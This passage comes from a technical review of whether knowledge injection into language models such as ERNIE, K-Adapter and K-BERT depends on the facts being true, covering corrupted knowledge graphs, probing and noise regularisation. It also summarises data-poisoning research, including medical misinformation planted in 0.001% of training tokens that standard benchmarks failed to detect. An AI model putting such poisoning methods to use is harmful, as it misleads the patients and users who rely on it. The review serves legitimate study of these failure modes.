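where 0.21 and 0.14 are the standard deviations across the five runs. The divisor is 4, where the interval for Fu and colleagues' results had 5, because Cao and colleagues seem to have computed their standard deviations by dividing by the number of runs instead of one less. On that assumption, the formula closely reproduces their p-values. True facts could therefore have added at most about 0.3 points on Natural Questions. The least precise of the seven comparisons is ACE 2005, where the interval is −0.2 ± 1.4.

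Outside FewRel, Cao and colleagues made 16 comparisons for each kind of swap across the three models. On average, models taught true facts scored 0.15 points higher than those taught same-type swaps and 0.03 points higher than those taught different-type swaps. Random variation could be masking a small benefit from true facts, but there is no sign of a large one. Cao and colleagues judged that different-type swaps had a slightly stronger effect overall, which they attributed to damage to the models' understanding of language, but the average scores outside FewRel show no such extra damage.

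These calculations account only for variation between fine-tuning runs. Pre-training BERT took about ten days, and Cao and colleagues appear to have done it only once for each version of Wikipedia. Two BERTs pre-trained on the same text with different seeds would also differ somewhat, so the true uncertainty is larger.

### Was there a gain to explain?

Cao and colleagues also concluded more broadly that injected facts are "not the core reason" for the improvements from earlier injection methods. That argument requires their own models to show an improvement first. The table compares their results with the scores that Zhang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues published for the models with and without injection. CosmosQA is a multiple-choice test of common sense about short passages.

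| Model and dataset | Published, no injection | Published, with injection | Cao: true facts | Cao: same-type swaps | Cao: different-type swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE, Open Entity | 73.56 | 75.56 | 73.85 | 74.13 | 74.26 |
| ERNIE, TACRED | 66.00 | 67.97 | 66.86 | 66.31 | 66.57 |
| K-Adapter, Open Entity | 76.23 | 77.53 | 76.05 | 76.05 | 76.12 |
| K-Adapter, TACRED | 71.25 | 71.89 | 70.81 | 70.47 | 70.44 |
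| K-Adapter, CosmosQA | 80.59 | 80.93 | 80.04 | 79.52 | 79.99 |

In Cao and colleagues' experiments, K-Adapter with true facts scored below plain RoBERTa on all three datasets, and ERNIE beat BERT by only 0.3 points on one dataset and 0.9 on the other. True facts therefore produced little or no gain for false facts to remove.

The comparison is rough because the baselines again come from other laboratories. With matching facts, Fu and colleagues' ERNIE scored 1.5 points higher on Open Entity than Cao and colleagues' version, so differences in set-up can be nearly as large as the published gain. Cao and colleagues could have avoided this problem by fine-tuning plain BERT and RoBERTa in their own code. Their ERNIE and K-Adapter results therefore provide little evidence about why injection had raised scores elsewhere. The BERT experiment doesn't have this weakness because it only compares versions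 of one model.

### The answer was in the document

Natural Questions and FEVER look like the best tests of whether stored facts matter, because people answer such questions from what they know. Cao and colleagues took both from *KILT* (2020), a benchmark of tasks that require specific knowledge from Wikipedia. A system normally has to find the relevant text first, but they gave the model the gold document, meaning the text that contains the answer or the evidence.

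Supplying a document turns the task into reading comprehension. If the question is who runs Apple and the document names Tim Cook, BERT can copy the name, regardless of what it learned about Bill Gates in pre-training. *How to Query Language Models?* describes earlier experiments in which relevant passages significantly raised BERT's scores even on LAMA's questions, without any fine-tuning.

The Natural Questions result shows that pre-training on false facts didn't make BERT worse at finding answers in a true document. But it is almost no evidence about how BERT would do if it had to supply the answers itself, because Cao and colleagues didn't ask the same questions without the document. If they had, the versions of BERT trained on false facts would probably have done worse, given how far recall fell on LAMA.

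The other tasks rarely require stored facts either. In named entity recognition and relation extraction, the sentence usually contains enough clues, as with Tim Cook's visit to Beijing. CosmosQA supplies a passage with each question, and recognising a paraphrase rarely requires knowing facts such as who runs a company. LAMA was the only test in the study that reliably required stored facts, and false facts hurt performance most on that test.

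### Overwriting and bypassing

Even on a task where stored facts would help, fine-tuning could overwrite some of them, because it changes all of BERT's weights. *BERTnesia* (2021) studies this by applying LAMA-style tests to fine-tuned models. Cao and colleagues report LAMA scores only for the pre-trained models. The version of BERT that learned true facts may have lost part of its lead in recall during fine-tuning, and running LAMA again afterward would have shown how much was left.

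Bypassing can explain the K-Adapter results. The final layer receives RoBERTa's output alongside the adapter's, and training may lead it to rely almost entirely on RoBERTa's. The adapter's weights stay fixed during fine-tuning and only RoBERTa's change, so the results can't be due to overwriting. Bypassing is plausible in ordinary models too, because the models in Kazemnejad and colleagues' experiment often failed to apply facts that they could recall before fine-tuning.

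The BERT experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than the one Cao and colleagues made, which is that recall can fall without lowering downstream accuracy. BERT lost about 60% of its LAMA score without a measurable loss on seven downstream tests. A developer who wants to improve results on tests like these has little reason to expect that raising a LAMA score will help. But the tests hardly require stored facts, so the experiment doesn't show that such facts are useless.

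### Newer models and a test that needs the facts

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, obtained a similar separation by discouraging models from storing facts at all. They trained small models to look up specific facts in a database, without rewarding them for predicting the facts it returned. With the database switched off, their 382-million-weight model completed 38.5% of factual statements correctly, compared with 52.0% for an ordinary model trained on the same Wikipedia text. On five tests of common sense and language understanding, the two kinds of model averaged 37.8 and 37.7. But guessing would give 30.7, so both models did too poorly for their near-equal scores to mean much.

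False facts can also go undetected when developers test a model. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors but matched uncorrupted models on the usual medical benchmarks.

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, ran the closest modern counterpart to Cao and colleagues' experiment, but added a task that does need the altered facts. They trained eight models, with 0.5 to 48 billion weights, on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". For each model, they trained a control on the same number of true statements with the same wording. When asked directly, the models trained on false statements preferred the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time.

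Tian and Rizoiu compared one 9-billion-weight model trained on false facts with its control on MMLU, a general benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. The model trained on false facts scored 0.31 points lower than the control, with a 95% interval from 0.86 points lower to 0.24 higher. Both models scored about 4 points below the original, so the extra training itself lowered the score far more than the false facts did.

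They then used the models in a game where a fixed program must pick a country's capital from eight cards with cities on them. The program asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, and picks the card that best fits the answers. Training on false facts lowered accuracy in all eight models, by 3.3 to 26.4 points, so the truth of the facts did matter when the task required them.

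The effect was still much smaller than the direct answers would suggest. Training on false statements made the program pick the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often. This is partly because the program can tolerate one wrong answer in seven, but the gap already appears in the model's answers, before the program makes its choice. When asked directly, the smallest model favoured the false capital every time. On a single yes-or-no question that separated the true capital from the false one, it favoured the false side on only 42% of boards, compared with 27% to 29% for models trained on true statements.

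Tian and Rizoiu also found the opposite mismatch, high recall but low accuracy, when they retrained falsely trained models on the correct capitals. The models again preferred the right answer in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but their accuracy in the game was 10.8%, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Models that had only ever received true statements reached 88.4% after the same extra training. When the original false statements had appeared alongside the true ones instead of replacing them, accuracy after correction was 82.7%.

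## Does a trained model's answer change when its knowledge is changed?

A trained model's answers sometimes change when its knowledge is changed, but sometimes the same system answers equally well with almost all of its knowledge deleted. *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation* (Raman, Chan and colleagues, 2020) reports that corrupting a knowledge graph eliminated its benefit on one set of common-sense questions but had almost no effect on another. Studies of the vectors inside such models also show that a fact can be present in a model without affecting its answers.

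### Freezing the model before changing the facts

In most of the experiments so far, researchers trained a separate model for each kind of knowledge, so each model could adapt to the kind it was given. The alternative is to train one model with real knowledge, freeze its weights, and then change the knowledge. If the model's accuracy depends on the facts, it should then fall.

A fall in accuracy is still ambiguous, because the altered input may contain worse facts or may just be unlike the training data. For example, G-Retriever did far worse with its graph token set to zero. But when Di Francesco and colleagues instead gave the trained model the average graph token from the training set, which also contains nothing specific to the question, accuracy fell by less than 2 points. So the zero token hurt accuracy mostly because it was unlike the inputs the model was trained on.

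If accuracy doesn't fall, the model didn't need the facts it received at test time. They may still have influenced its weights during training.

### Corrupting ConceptNet

Raman and colleagues tested two systems, RN and MHGRN, which answer multiple-choice questions with help from ConceptNet. In both, the smaller BERT turns the question and one candidate answer into a text vector. A second network takes the part of ConceptNet around the concepts they mention and condenses it into a graph vector. A small classifier $g$ then computes a score

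$$S = g(\mathbf{h}_{\text{text}},\, \mathbf{h}_{\text{graph}})$$

for each candidate, and the system picks the highest. Nothing in this design forces the classifier to give the graph vector much weight.

After training, they froze the system and altered every edge (link) in the graph, in one of several ways. Take the edge (child, AtLocation, classroom):

- Relation swapping exchanges "AtLocation" for the relation of another random edge.
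- Relation replacement puts in the relation that a separate scoring model rates as least plausible for "child" and "classroom".
- Edge rewiring replaces "classroom" with a concept that has no link to "child".
- Edge deletion removes all but ten edges in the entire graph.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three runs. It also includes a learned method of replacing relations and three tests with zeros or random numbers.

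| Knowledge at test time | CommonsenseQA, RN | CommonsenseQA, MHGRN | OpenBookQA, RN | OpenBookQA, MHGRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph (separate model) | 53.41 | 53.41 | 62.00 | 62.00 |
| Original graph | 56.87 | 57.21 | 66.80 | 68.00 |
| Relations swapped | 53.42 | 53.42 | 67.00 | 67.30 |
| Relations replaced | 53.42 | 52.22 | 66.80 | 67.60 |
| Edges rewired | 53.42 | 52.22 | 66.60 | 67.00 |
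| All but ten edges deleted | 52.21 | 51.00 | 66.80 | 67.60 |
| Relations replaced by a learned policy | 55.21 | 55.52 | 67.30 | 67.70 |
| Graph vector set to zero | 53.10 | 53.99 | 64.80 | 66.40 |
| Random graph vector | 52.60 | 52.48 | 64.75 | 65.90 |
| Random entity and relation vectors | 53.02 | 54.03 | 64.45 | 64.85 |

On CommonsenseQA, the graph raises RN's score by about 3.5 points, and each of the simple changes removes that entire gain. Swapping relations is a fairly gentle change because it keeps every link between concepts and the overall mix of relations. The scoring model still gave the resulting facts a plausibility of 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.94 for the original graph. Since even this change removed the gain, the systems depended on having the correct relations between concepts on this dataset.

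On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, RN scored 66.80 both with the full graph and with only ten edges left, while the model without a graph scored 62.00. The 4.8-point gain therefore did not come from the facts available at test time. Individual answers could still have changed when the edges were removed, since accuracy only measures how many answers were correct. The gain is also small, at 24 of the 500 test questions.

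Raman and colleagues conclude that one can perturb the graph extensively "with little to no effect on performance". This is accurate for OpenBookQA, but on CommonsenseQA it holds at best for the learned policy. The results most likely differ because CommonsenseQA's questions were built from links in the graph, ConceptNet, whereas OpenBookQA's were not.

Oddly, the score 53.42 appears four times in the CommonsenseQA results, across two systems and three kinds of damage, and it is within 0.01 of the score of the model that never had a graph. A system whose graph vector had become useless might give the same answers however the graph was damaged, but that wouldn't explain why two separately trained systems agree to the second decimal. The conclusion that the gain disappeared doesn't depend on these exact figures, since the zero and random vectors give similar scores.

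Replacing the graph network's vector with zeros or random numbers is a less informative test on OpenBookQA. It lowered RN's accuracy by about 2 points, while deleting nearly every fact did not lower it. Zeros or random numbers may be unfamiliar to the classifier, whereas the graph network still produces a vector roughly like those in training even with almost no edges. If so, the deletion result is the better estimate of how much the facts helped. But 2 points here is ten questions, so the difference could also be noise.

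### A search for helpful falsehoods

The learned policy, the method behind the paper's title, is a network trained by trial and error to replace relations in the graph. At each step it starts from a random concept, chooses one of that concept's edges, and picks a new relation from the least plausible ones. It periodically receives a reward, which is higher when the frozen system's predictions are closer to the correct answers.

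With this policy, RN kept about half of its gain on CommonsenseQA even though the facts had become very implausible (0.32 on the same scale). Simple relation replacement made the facts about as implausible (0.33), but RN then kept none of its gain. The difference must come from the search. The policy used the correct answers to select each falsehood partly for its effect on accuracy, so the resulting graphs are not random. Such a graph can contain useful information in a form that makes no sense to a person.

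For example, one question is about James, who chose not to print some cards because he wanted to be more personal. The path to the right answer in the original graph lists "print" as an antonym of "handwritten". The policy changed the relation from Antonym to NotDesires, and MHGRN still answered correctly. This shows that the relation didn't need its ordinary meaning to be useful to the system, but not that any other relation would have worked as well.

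Raman and colleagues also asked three people to rate the paths that MHGRN had weighted most heavily in a sample of 30 questions it had answered correctly. With the original graph, the ratings for relevance to the question averaged only 0.08 on CommonsenseQA and 0.11 on OpenBookQA, on a scale from 0 to 1. The raters agreed with each other only slightly, but the scores are so low that these paths can hardly serve as explanations of the answers, even when their facts are true.

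Raman and colleagues found that changing every relation in a recommender system's graph of songs or films moved the score by at most 0.2 points. Deleting nearly all the edges, however, brought the score to about the level reached without a graph, or below it. These results fit the idea that such systems partly count edges. In *KG4RecEval*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) retrained ten recommenders on altered graphs instead of freezing them. Across four datasets, removing facts or making them false often did not lower accuracy.

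A system that takes its answers more directly from its graph can depend on it much more. *ARIA* (2026) describes a materials science system that falls back on analogies when the graph has no suitable entry, and on reasoning without the graph when analogies also fail. Deleting 80% of the edges lowered its score from 0.753 to 0.662, about a third of the drop seen without a graph. Reversing relations, for example from "enables" to "inhibits", did more harm than other kinds of corruption because it produced confident wrong answers where a deletion would have left a gap.

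### Two runs of the same ERNIE

In their main experiment, Fu and colleagues retrained ERNIE for each kind of knowledge, but in an appendix they describe a test with fixed weights. They ran a trained ERNIE twice on the same sentences, once with the matching entities and once with random ones, and compared the vectors in each layer.

The most important of these is the sentence vector, which belongs to a special token that BERT and ERNIE put at the start of every text. The output layer computes its answer from this token's final vector. No entity is linked to the token, so knowledge can reach it only through attention to the names in the sentence. On Open Entity, the vectors for the names differed between the two runs once ERNIE began mixing in the entities, but the sentence vector barely changed, with a cosine similarity generally above 98% in every layer.

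High similarity doesn't prove that a difference is harmless. Di Francesco and colleagues tested the language model Qwen2.5, with 3 billion weights, on the ExplaGraphs benchmark. The graph tokens for different questions had an average similarity of 0.998, yet computing the token from the wrong graph lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. Fu and colleagues recognised this problem, so they also compared ERNIE's predictions. On TACRED, more than 99.6% of the predictions were the same with random entities as with matching ones.

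F1 on TACRED could have changed more than the percentage suggests. The test set has 15,509 examples, so up to 62 predictions may have changed. Only 3,325 of the examples state a relation, and F1 doesn't count correct answers of "no relation". If all 62 changes had turned right answers into wrong ones, F1 would have fallen by about 2 points, as much as ERNIE's published gain over BERT. It is very unlikely that all the changes went one way, so the matching entities probably added much less than 2 points. The published comparison counts changed predictions without separating new errors from corrections.

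The choice of datasets limits the test too. In Fu and colleagues' runs, ERNIE scored below BERT on TACRED, so there was no advantage over BERT for random entities to remove. They did not repeat the comparison on FewRel, where matching facts had helped. The result confirms that ERNIE hardly used its entities on the tasks where retraining had already suggested this.

### How much did the models absorb?

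K-Adapter receives no facts at test time, because its knowledge is in its weights. Hou and colleagues therefore looked for traces of the facts by comparing each model's vectors before and after injection, for both K-Adapter and ERNIE. For every entity, they averaged the vectors of the tokens in its name, which gave a vector $\mathbf{x}_i$ from the plain model and $\mathbf{h}_i$ from the injected one. They then trained a small network, the probe, to predict the new vector from the old vectors of the entity and its neighbours in the knowledge graph. Leaving out some learned transformations, the prediction is

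$$\mathbf{h}_i \approx F\Big(a_{ii}\,\mathbf{x}_i + \sum_{j} a_{ij}\,\mathbf{x}_j\Big), \qquad a_{ii} + \sum_j a_{ij} = 1$$

where $j$ runs over the neighbours. If injection taught the model that Adam Smith was born in Kirkcaldy, then his new vector should have moved in a way that Kirkcaldy's old vector helps to predict, and the probe should give Kirkcaldy a noticeable weight $a_{ij}$. Hou and colleagues counted a triple as absorbed if this weight was above 0.1. Kirkcaldy, at 0.108, just passes. Hawaii, as the location of the Mauna Kea Observatory, gets 0.060 and fails.

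By this rule, K-Adapter absorbed 28.9% of its triples. The paper puts ERNIE in the same 20% to 30% range, but its detailed tables give the share of entities ERNIE absorbed rather than triples, as 62% in one place and 68% in another. The two models' figures are not directly comparable.

The rule also limits each entity to nine neighbours above 0.1, because the weights for an entity sum to 1. China has far more than nine neighbours, so the rule would reject most of its triples no matter what the model had learned. This may partly explain why the relation "country" reaches only 0.12%, and it weakens the conclusion that the models fail to absorb facts about popular entities. This limit can't explain why K-Adapter absorbed fewer than 0.01% of dates of birth and death. The weight for Barack Obama's date of birth, for example, is about $10^{-30}$, far below any reasonable cut-off. Hou and colleagues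 suggest that models of this type represent times and numbers poorly.

More training text didn't help either. K-Adapter's triples varied in how many matching sentences they had in its training data, but this number had almost no correlation with the probe's weight (−0.006).

To check the probe, the researchers retrained K-Adapter on only the 10% of sentences that went with absorbed triples. It scored 75.95 on Open Entity, compared with 75.94 for the full version, and 76.59 on FIGER, compared with 76.69. They took this as evidence that the discarded facts had never been absorbed. But RoBERTa's published score on Open Entity is 76.23 without any adapter, so K-Adapter showed no gain there that discarding facts could have removed. Better evidence for the probe is that the models did worse on FIGER when the researchers discarded the absorbed facts and kept the rest.

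When Hou and colleagues removed the Open Entity test sentences that mentioned absorbed entities, ERNIE's F1 was 22.7 points lower on the remaining 27% than on the full set. K-Adapter's F1 fell by only 0.4 points. ERNIE's drop is expected if it used the knowledge it had absorbed, but the remaining sentences may also have been harder for other reasons. Retesting the same sentences after changing the stored facts would distinguish between these explanations.

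### Facts that are present but unused

A probe can find a fact that the model never uses. Di Francesco and colleagues demonstrated this by making G-Retriever's near-identical graph tokens distinct. They first trained the graph network alone to give different graphs clearly different vectors, then froze it and trained a new connection to the language model, along with a separate constant token. With Llama 2, the average similarity between graph tokens fell from above 0.99 to between 0.10 and 0.14, so the tokens could carry information about individual graphs.

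To test whether Llama 2 used that information, they computed the token from a different graph but kept all weights, the question and the written description of the original graph the same.

| Benchmark | Original G-Retriever | With distinct tokens | Change when the token comes from another graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 70.33 | 69.90 | −1.97 |
| SceneGraphs | 81.35 | 72.50 | −5.30 |
| ExplaGraphs | 85.56 | 85.74 | −1.44 |

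By the 2-point standard, the wrong graph mattered only on SceneGraphs. The system used its graph token there, but was nearly 9 points less accurate than the original G-Retriever, which didn't use its token. Making a model depend on its knowledge can evidently make it worse overall, perhaps because the written description is easier to use than the token's vector.

On ExplaGraphs, the token contained information about its graph, but the model didn't use it. A simple probe ranked the written descriptions of many graphs by how well they matched a given token. The correct description had a median rank of 41, compared with 139 for a token without information. Yet changing the graph had no clear effect on the model's answers. Removing the written description from the prompt didn't make the model use the token either.

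The team also trained a version for WebQSP whose graph network received the question but no information about what the entities were. It scored 72.73, higher than either version in the table. Replacing its token with one from another example lowered the score by 5.7 points, but computing the token from another graph with the original question lowered it by only 2.0, just below their threshold. Most of the useful information in the token had come from the question, which the model already had in its prompt. Someone who only swapped whole tokens would have wrongly attributed the effect of that information to the graph.

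### Moving a fact to another layer

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, studied where in a model a newly learned fact is available. They fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on facts, mostly new to the models, from a biomedical and an academic knowledge graph. One pair of facts was that the embryo expresses the gene IGFBP3 and that the drug mecasermin targets it. The test question, "Which drug targets the genes that the embryo expresses?", required both facts.

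The models learned the separate facts almost perfectly but could rarely combine them. Qwen2.5-7B recalled 99.6% of the biomedical facts but correctly answered only 12.4% of the questions that required combining them.

Dai and colleagues used a method they call self-patching to find out whether the missing information was somewhere in the model. They ran the model on the combined question, copied the vector of the first entity (here "embryo") from one layer, inserted it at another layer of the same model, and let the computation continue from there. They tried every pair of layers after each round of training.

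Moving vectors between layers rarely helped before the model had learned a fact. Afterward, moving them between certain pairs of layers produced the right answer, although the model still failed without the move. In a case where the model eventually succeeded by itself, the set of effective pairs grew with further training until no move was necessary. In a failed case, the set stopped growing too early. A proposed explanation is that training only needs to make the model recall the fact when asked directly. After that, the training error is close to zero, and little pressure remains to make the fact available in the middle layers, where the model combines facts.

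Self-patching with the most effective layers raised Qwen's accuracy on combined biomedical questions from 12.4% to 50.4%. Across all six models and both graphs, it increased accuracy by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2. These figures are upper bounds because the researchers tried hundreds of layer pairs and chose the ones that worked, and some pairs will work by luck. They report that the gains far exceeded those from control changes to the vectors, so luck is unlikely to be the main reason.

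They also turned the finding into a training method that avoids this problem. During fine-tuning, the method pushes an entity's vector in one middle layer towards its vector in a later layer, using the same two layers for every fact. This improved accuracy on combined questions in all four models they tested and nearly doubled it for Qwen2.5, with no patching at test time. A fact's location inside the model therefore seems to affect whether the model can use it. Other obstacles remain, because even with the best choice of layers, most models still got more than half of the combined questions wrong.

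## Why might random facts or noise help at all?

Random facts probably don't help ERNIE. Most likely, its lead over BERT comes from extra pre-training, and the fine-tuned model makes little use of the entities it receives. K-BERT's results are harder to explain, because it has no extra pre-training and yet scored at least a point above BERT's published results with random triples and even with noise.

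There are four explanations to consider:

- Overload: the knowledge source is too large and messy for the model to sort out, so it treats all of it as noise.
- Regularisation: unpredictable input keeps the model from fitting its training examples too closely, which is also how some kinds of data augmentation work.
- A gain from elsewhere: the improvement comes from extra pre-training, extra weights or better tuning, and the model learns to ignore the knowledge.
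- Form without meaning: the model uses some feature of how the knowledge arrives, such as where it is or how many links it has, but not what it states.

### Overload

Fu and colleagues favour the explanation that a model can't disentangle all the knowledge in ERNIE's entity vectors during fine-tuning, since they condense 24 million triples about five million entities. If so, matching facts should help more than random ones when the model receives only a few, and the advantage should shrink as it receives more.

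To test this, they gave BERT triples written as text. They put each entity's title in front of its name and added its triples at the end, so the Tim Cook sentence might end with "(Beijing capital China)". They then varied the number of triples, starting from an average of one for every ten names, and measured how much higher BERT scored with matching triples than with random ones. On both Open Entity and FewRel, this advantage generally shrank as they added more triples.

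The result suggests that BERT can benefit from a few matching facts, but their advantage over random ones may have shrunk for several reasons. Fu and colleagues report only the difference between the scores with matching and random triples, so it is unclear which score changed. If too many triples overloaded BERT, the score with matching triples would have levelled off or fallen. If the score with random triples rose instead, regularisation would be the better explanation. The later triples may also have been less useful than the first ones, or some may not have fit within BERT's maximum input length.

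The test also suits ERNIE poorly, because ERNIE receives one vector per name no matter how many triples the graph contains. A better test would keep the amount of injected knowledge fixed and change the size of the graph. Fu and colleagues propose a smaller and cleaner source as a remedy, which comes closer to this better test.

K-BERT's accuracy seems to depend slightly on whether it receives real facts or noise, but real facts don't consistently do better. On financial news, K-BERT scored about 0.3 points higher with matching triples from either of two Chinese knowledge graphs than with noise. On medical records, it scored 0.2 and 0.3 points lower with triples from the same two graphs than with noise. All four differences fall outside their 95% intervals, three of them only just.

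*Drop Redundant, Shrink Irrelevant* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2021) grouped test examples by how often their entities appear in Wikipedia. On examples with common entities, ERNIE and KnowBert did not always beat BERT and were sometimes slightly worse. The proposed reason is that BERT already learned these facts in pre-training, so injecting them again mostly adds errors. This explanation attributes the result to redundancy rather than overload, and it implies that matching facts can still help with rare entities.

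In the other experiment, Zhang, Deng and colleagues replaced a growing share of the entities with entities of a different type, and F1 fell further as the share grew. If the entities had acted only as noise, F1 would not have fallen. This conflicts with Fu and colleagues' results, and the reason isn't clear. Zhang, Deng and colleagues trained their own ERNIE starting from RoBERTa, and it may have relied on its entities more than the original did. They also don't make clear whether they replaced the entities during fine-tuning or only in testing. Replacing them only in testing would do more harm to a model that had learned to rely on correct entities.

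A simpler possibility is that the supposedly matching facts often don't match the text. Zhang, Deng and colleagues note that TagMe, the entity linker ERNIE uses, has an F1 between 37 and 72 on various benchmarks. Fu and colleagues' matching condition probably contained many wrong or missing links, which would reduce its advantage over random facts even for a model that used the injected knowledge perfectly.

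Overload and bad linking explain why matching facts do no better than random ones, but not why random facts would beat no facts.

### Regularisation

A model overfits when it learns details of its training examples that don't hold for new ones. Open Entity has only 2,000 training sentences and BERT has 110 million weights, so overfitting is a real risk. Adding noise to the inputs is an old remedy, and a model with a single weight shows how it works.

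Suppose the model predicts a target $t$ from an input $x$ as $wx$, and training adds noise $\varepsilon$ to $x$, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(t - w(x+\varepsilon))^2\big] = (t-wx)^2 - 2w(t-wx)\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon] + w^2\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon^2] = (t-wx)^2 + \sigma^2 w^2$$

The middle term vanishes because the noise averages to zero. Training with noise is therefore the same, on average, as training without noise and adding a penalty of $\sigma^2 w^2$, which favours small weights. For example, if the inputs have an average square of 1 and the best weight without noise is 2, noise with a variance of 0.25 lowers the best weight to 1.6. With a smaller weight, the output changes less in response to small differences between inputs, so the model is less able to fit chance patterns in the training data.

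Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, extended this result to neural networks. For a network with inputs $x_i$ and outputs $y_k$,

$$\text{error with noise} \;\approx\; \text{error without noise} \;+\; \sigma^2 \,\Big\langle \sum_{i,k} \Big(\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial x_i}\Big)^2 \Big\rangle$$

where the angle brackets denote an average over the data. The penalty is the squared slope of the outputs with respect to the inputs, which is $w^2$ in the linear case. The approximation assumes a large dataset and small noise that is independent for each input. The full expansion has another term, with second derivatives, but Bishop showed that it vanishes to this order at the best fit, where the network's output is the average target. *Training with Noise* also derives a similar penalty for classification. *PRISM* (2026) makes the same kind of calculation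 for noise in the word vectors of language models, where the penalty depends on the curvature of the training error.

Noise injection as Fu and colleagues used it is different, because it puts noise in place of the knowledge and leaves the text alone. Consider a model $wx + vk$, where $x$ is the text and $k$ the knowledge. If $k$ is pure noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(t - wx - vk)^2\big] = (t-wx)^2 + \sigma^2 v^2$$

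Now the penalty falls only on $v$, the weight on the knowledge input, and $w$ can overfit as much as before. The best choice is $v = 0$, which ignores the knowledge input. A real network mixes the two inputs and passes the result through more layers, so any noise it doesn't block can also regularise the weights that process the text. But training can always reduce the penalty by blocking the noise.

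Fu and colleagues looked for regularisation in ERNIE by comparing its loss (the error that training minimises) on the training and validation examples of Open Entity. In an overfitted model, the training loss is much lower than the validation loss. They report that matching facts, random facts and noise all narrowed this gap, but they don't say how large the gap was without injection, so the effect could be large or negligible.

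The only figures Fu and colleagues give are hard to interpret. They write that the gap became smaller when they changed the magnitude of the knowledge vector "from 0.173 to 0.170". Read literally, this means that they shrank the vector by about 2% and got more regularisation, although they argue that larger perturbations should regularise more. If the figures are instead the gap before and after the change, it narrowed by only 0.003, and they don't report how much it varies between runs. They add that the change may have hurt performance. A narrower gap doesn't guarantee a better model, because it can result from a worse fit to the training data with no improvement on new data. They call the hypothesis "perhaps wild" and present it as one possibility among many.

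Zhang and colleagues had already suggested that regularisation explained ERNIE's results on FIGER. The dataset's two million training examples have automatic labels, some of them wrong, while people labelled its 563 test examples. ERNIE's labels matched the human ones exactly in 57.2% of cases, compared with 52.0% for BERT. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the external knowledge had kept ERNIE from fitting the wrong labels. If it did so by regularising the model, random entities might have worked as well, but the researchers didn't test any.

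Two studies outside language models offer some support. Kapoor, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Embedding Approaches under Non-adversarial Attacks*, randomly altered triples while training entity vectors. This sometimes improved methods that had performed poorly, and they attribute the improvement to regularisation.

The closer parallel is *Conditioning noise is a free regularizer for LoRA fine-tuning* (2026), which is about detecting flaws in images of tissue samples. The model takes an extra vector with each image, and making that vector random during fine-tuning helped. The benefit remained when the vectors changed at every training step, so the model was not using them to recognise individual images. This looks like regularisation, but Bishop's formula doesn't describe it well. Under that formula, increasing the standard deviation of the noise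 eightfold should make the penalty 64 times as large, but the increase had no measurable effect.

### Noise in the word vectors of larger models

*NEFTune* (Jain, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence that noise can improve the fine-tuning of language models. They fine-tuned models such as Llama 2 to follow instructions and, during training only, added random noise to each number in the word vectors. The noise was drawn between −1 and 1 and multiplied by $\alpha/\sqrt{Ld}$, where $L$ is the number of tokens, $d$ is the length of each word vector and $\alpha$ is a setting between 5 and 15. For a text of 500 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers, $\alpha = 5$ changes each number by at most 0.0035. This alters a word vector much less than replacing an entity's whole vector does. Even at the highest setting they used, each noisy vector was still closer to the original token's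 vector than to any other token's.

The AlpacaEval test uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. Adding noise while fine-tuning the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 on the Alpaca dataset raised its win rate on this test from 29.8% to 64.7%. The average gain across four datasets was 15 points. The model trained with noise had a higher loss on its training data but a slightly lower loss on a different dataset, and its answers copied the training answers less closely. These results are consistent with noise reducing overfitting.

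However, the answers also became nearly three times as long, growing from 375 to 1,062 characters on average, and judges tend to prefer longer answers. Jain and colleagues therefore tested whether an earlier Llama model could match the gain by writing longer answers without noise training. Its win rate was 32% with ordinary training and 62% with noise. Forcing the ordinarily trained model to write answers as long as the noise-trained model's raised its win rate to 39%, and asking it for long and comprehensive answers raised it to 48%. Length therefore seems to explain part of the gain but not all of it. The gain also depends on the judge. For Llama 2 on Alpaca, it was 35 points with GPT-4 as the judge but 14 with ChatGPT. Jain and colleagues also selected the noise level by its AlpacaEval score, which favours the noisy models a little, and they acknowledge that they don't conclusively understand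 why the method works.

Later tests found smaller effects. *Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) used AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with those of the stronger GPT-4 Turbo. Noise raised the 7-billion-weight Llama 2's win rate from 6.00% to 7.88%, while answer length barely changed. But it added only 0.32 percentage points for the 13-billion-weight version and 0.20 for the 7-billion-weight Mistral. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, two of the three models improved by less than 0.2 points and the third got worse. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) also describes NEFTune's benefits as context-dependent.

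In Jain and colleagues' experiments, noise improved chat quality but did not change scores on four multiple-choice benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The benchmark result may be more relevant to knowledge injection, because the tasks on which ERNIE and K-BERT improved also have fixed right answers, and a model can't gain points on them through length or style.

*From Noise to Diversity* (2026) describes a method that appends random vectors to a language model's input and requires no fine-tuning. Any benefit from this method can't come from reduced overfitting, so an improvement from noise is not in itself evidence of regularisation.

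### A gain from elsewhere

ERNIE had an extra round of pre-training on about 4.5 billion tokens of Wikipedia text, and it has about 4 million more weights than BERT. Either difference could raise its scores even if the fine-tuned model never used an entity.

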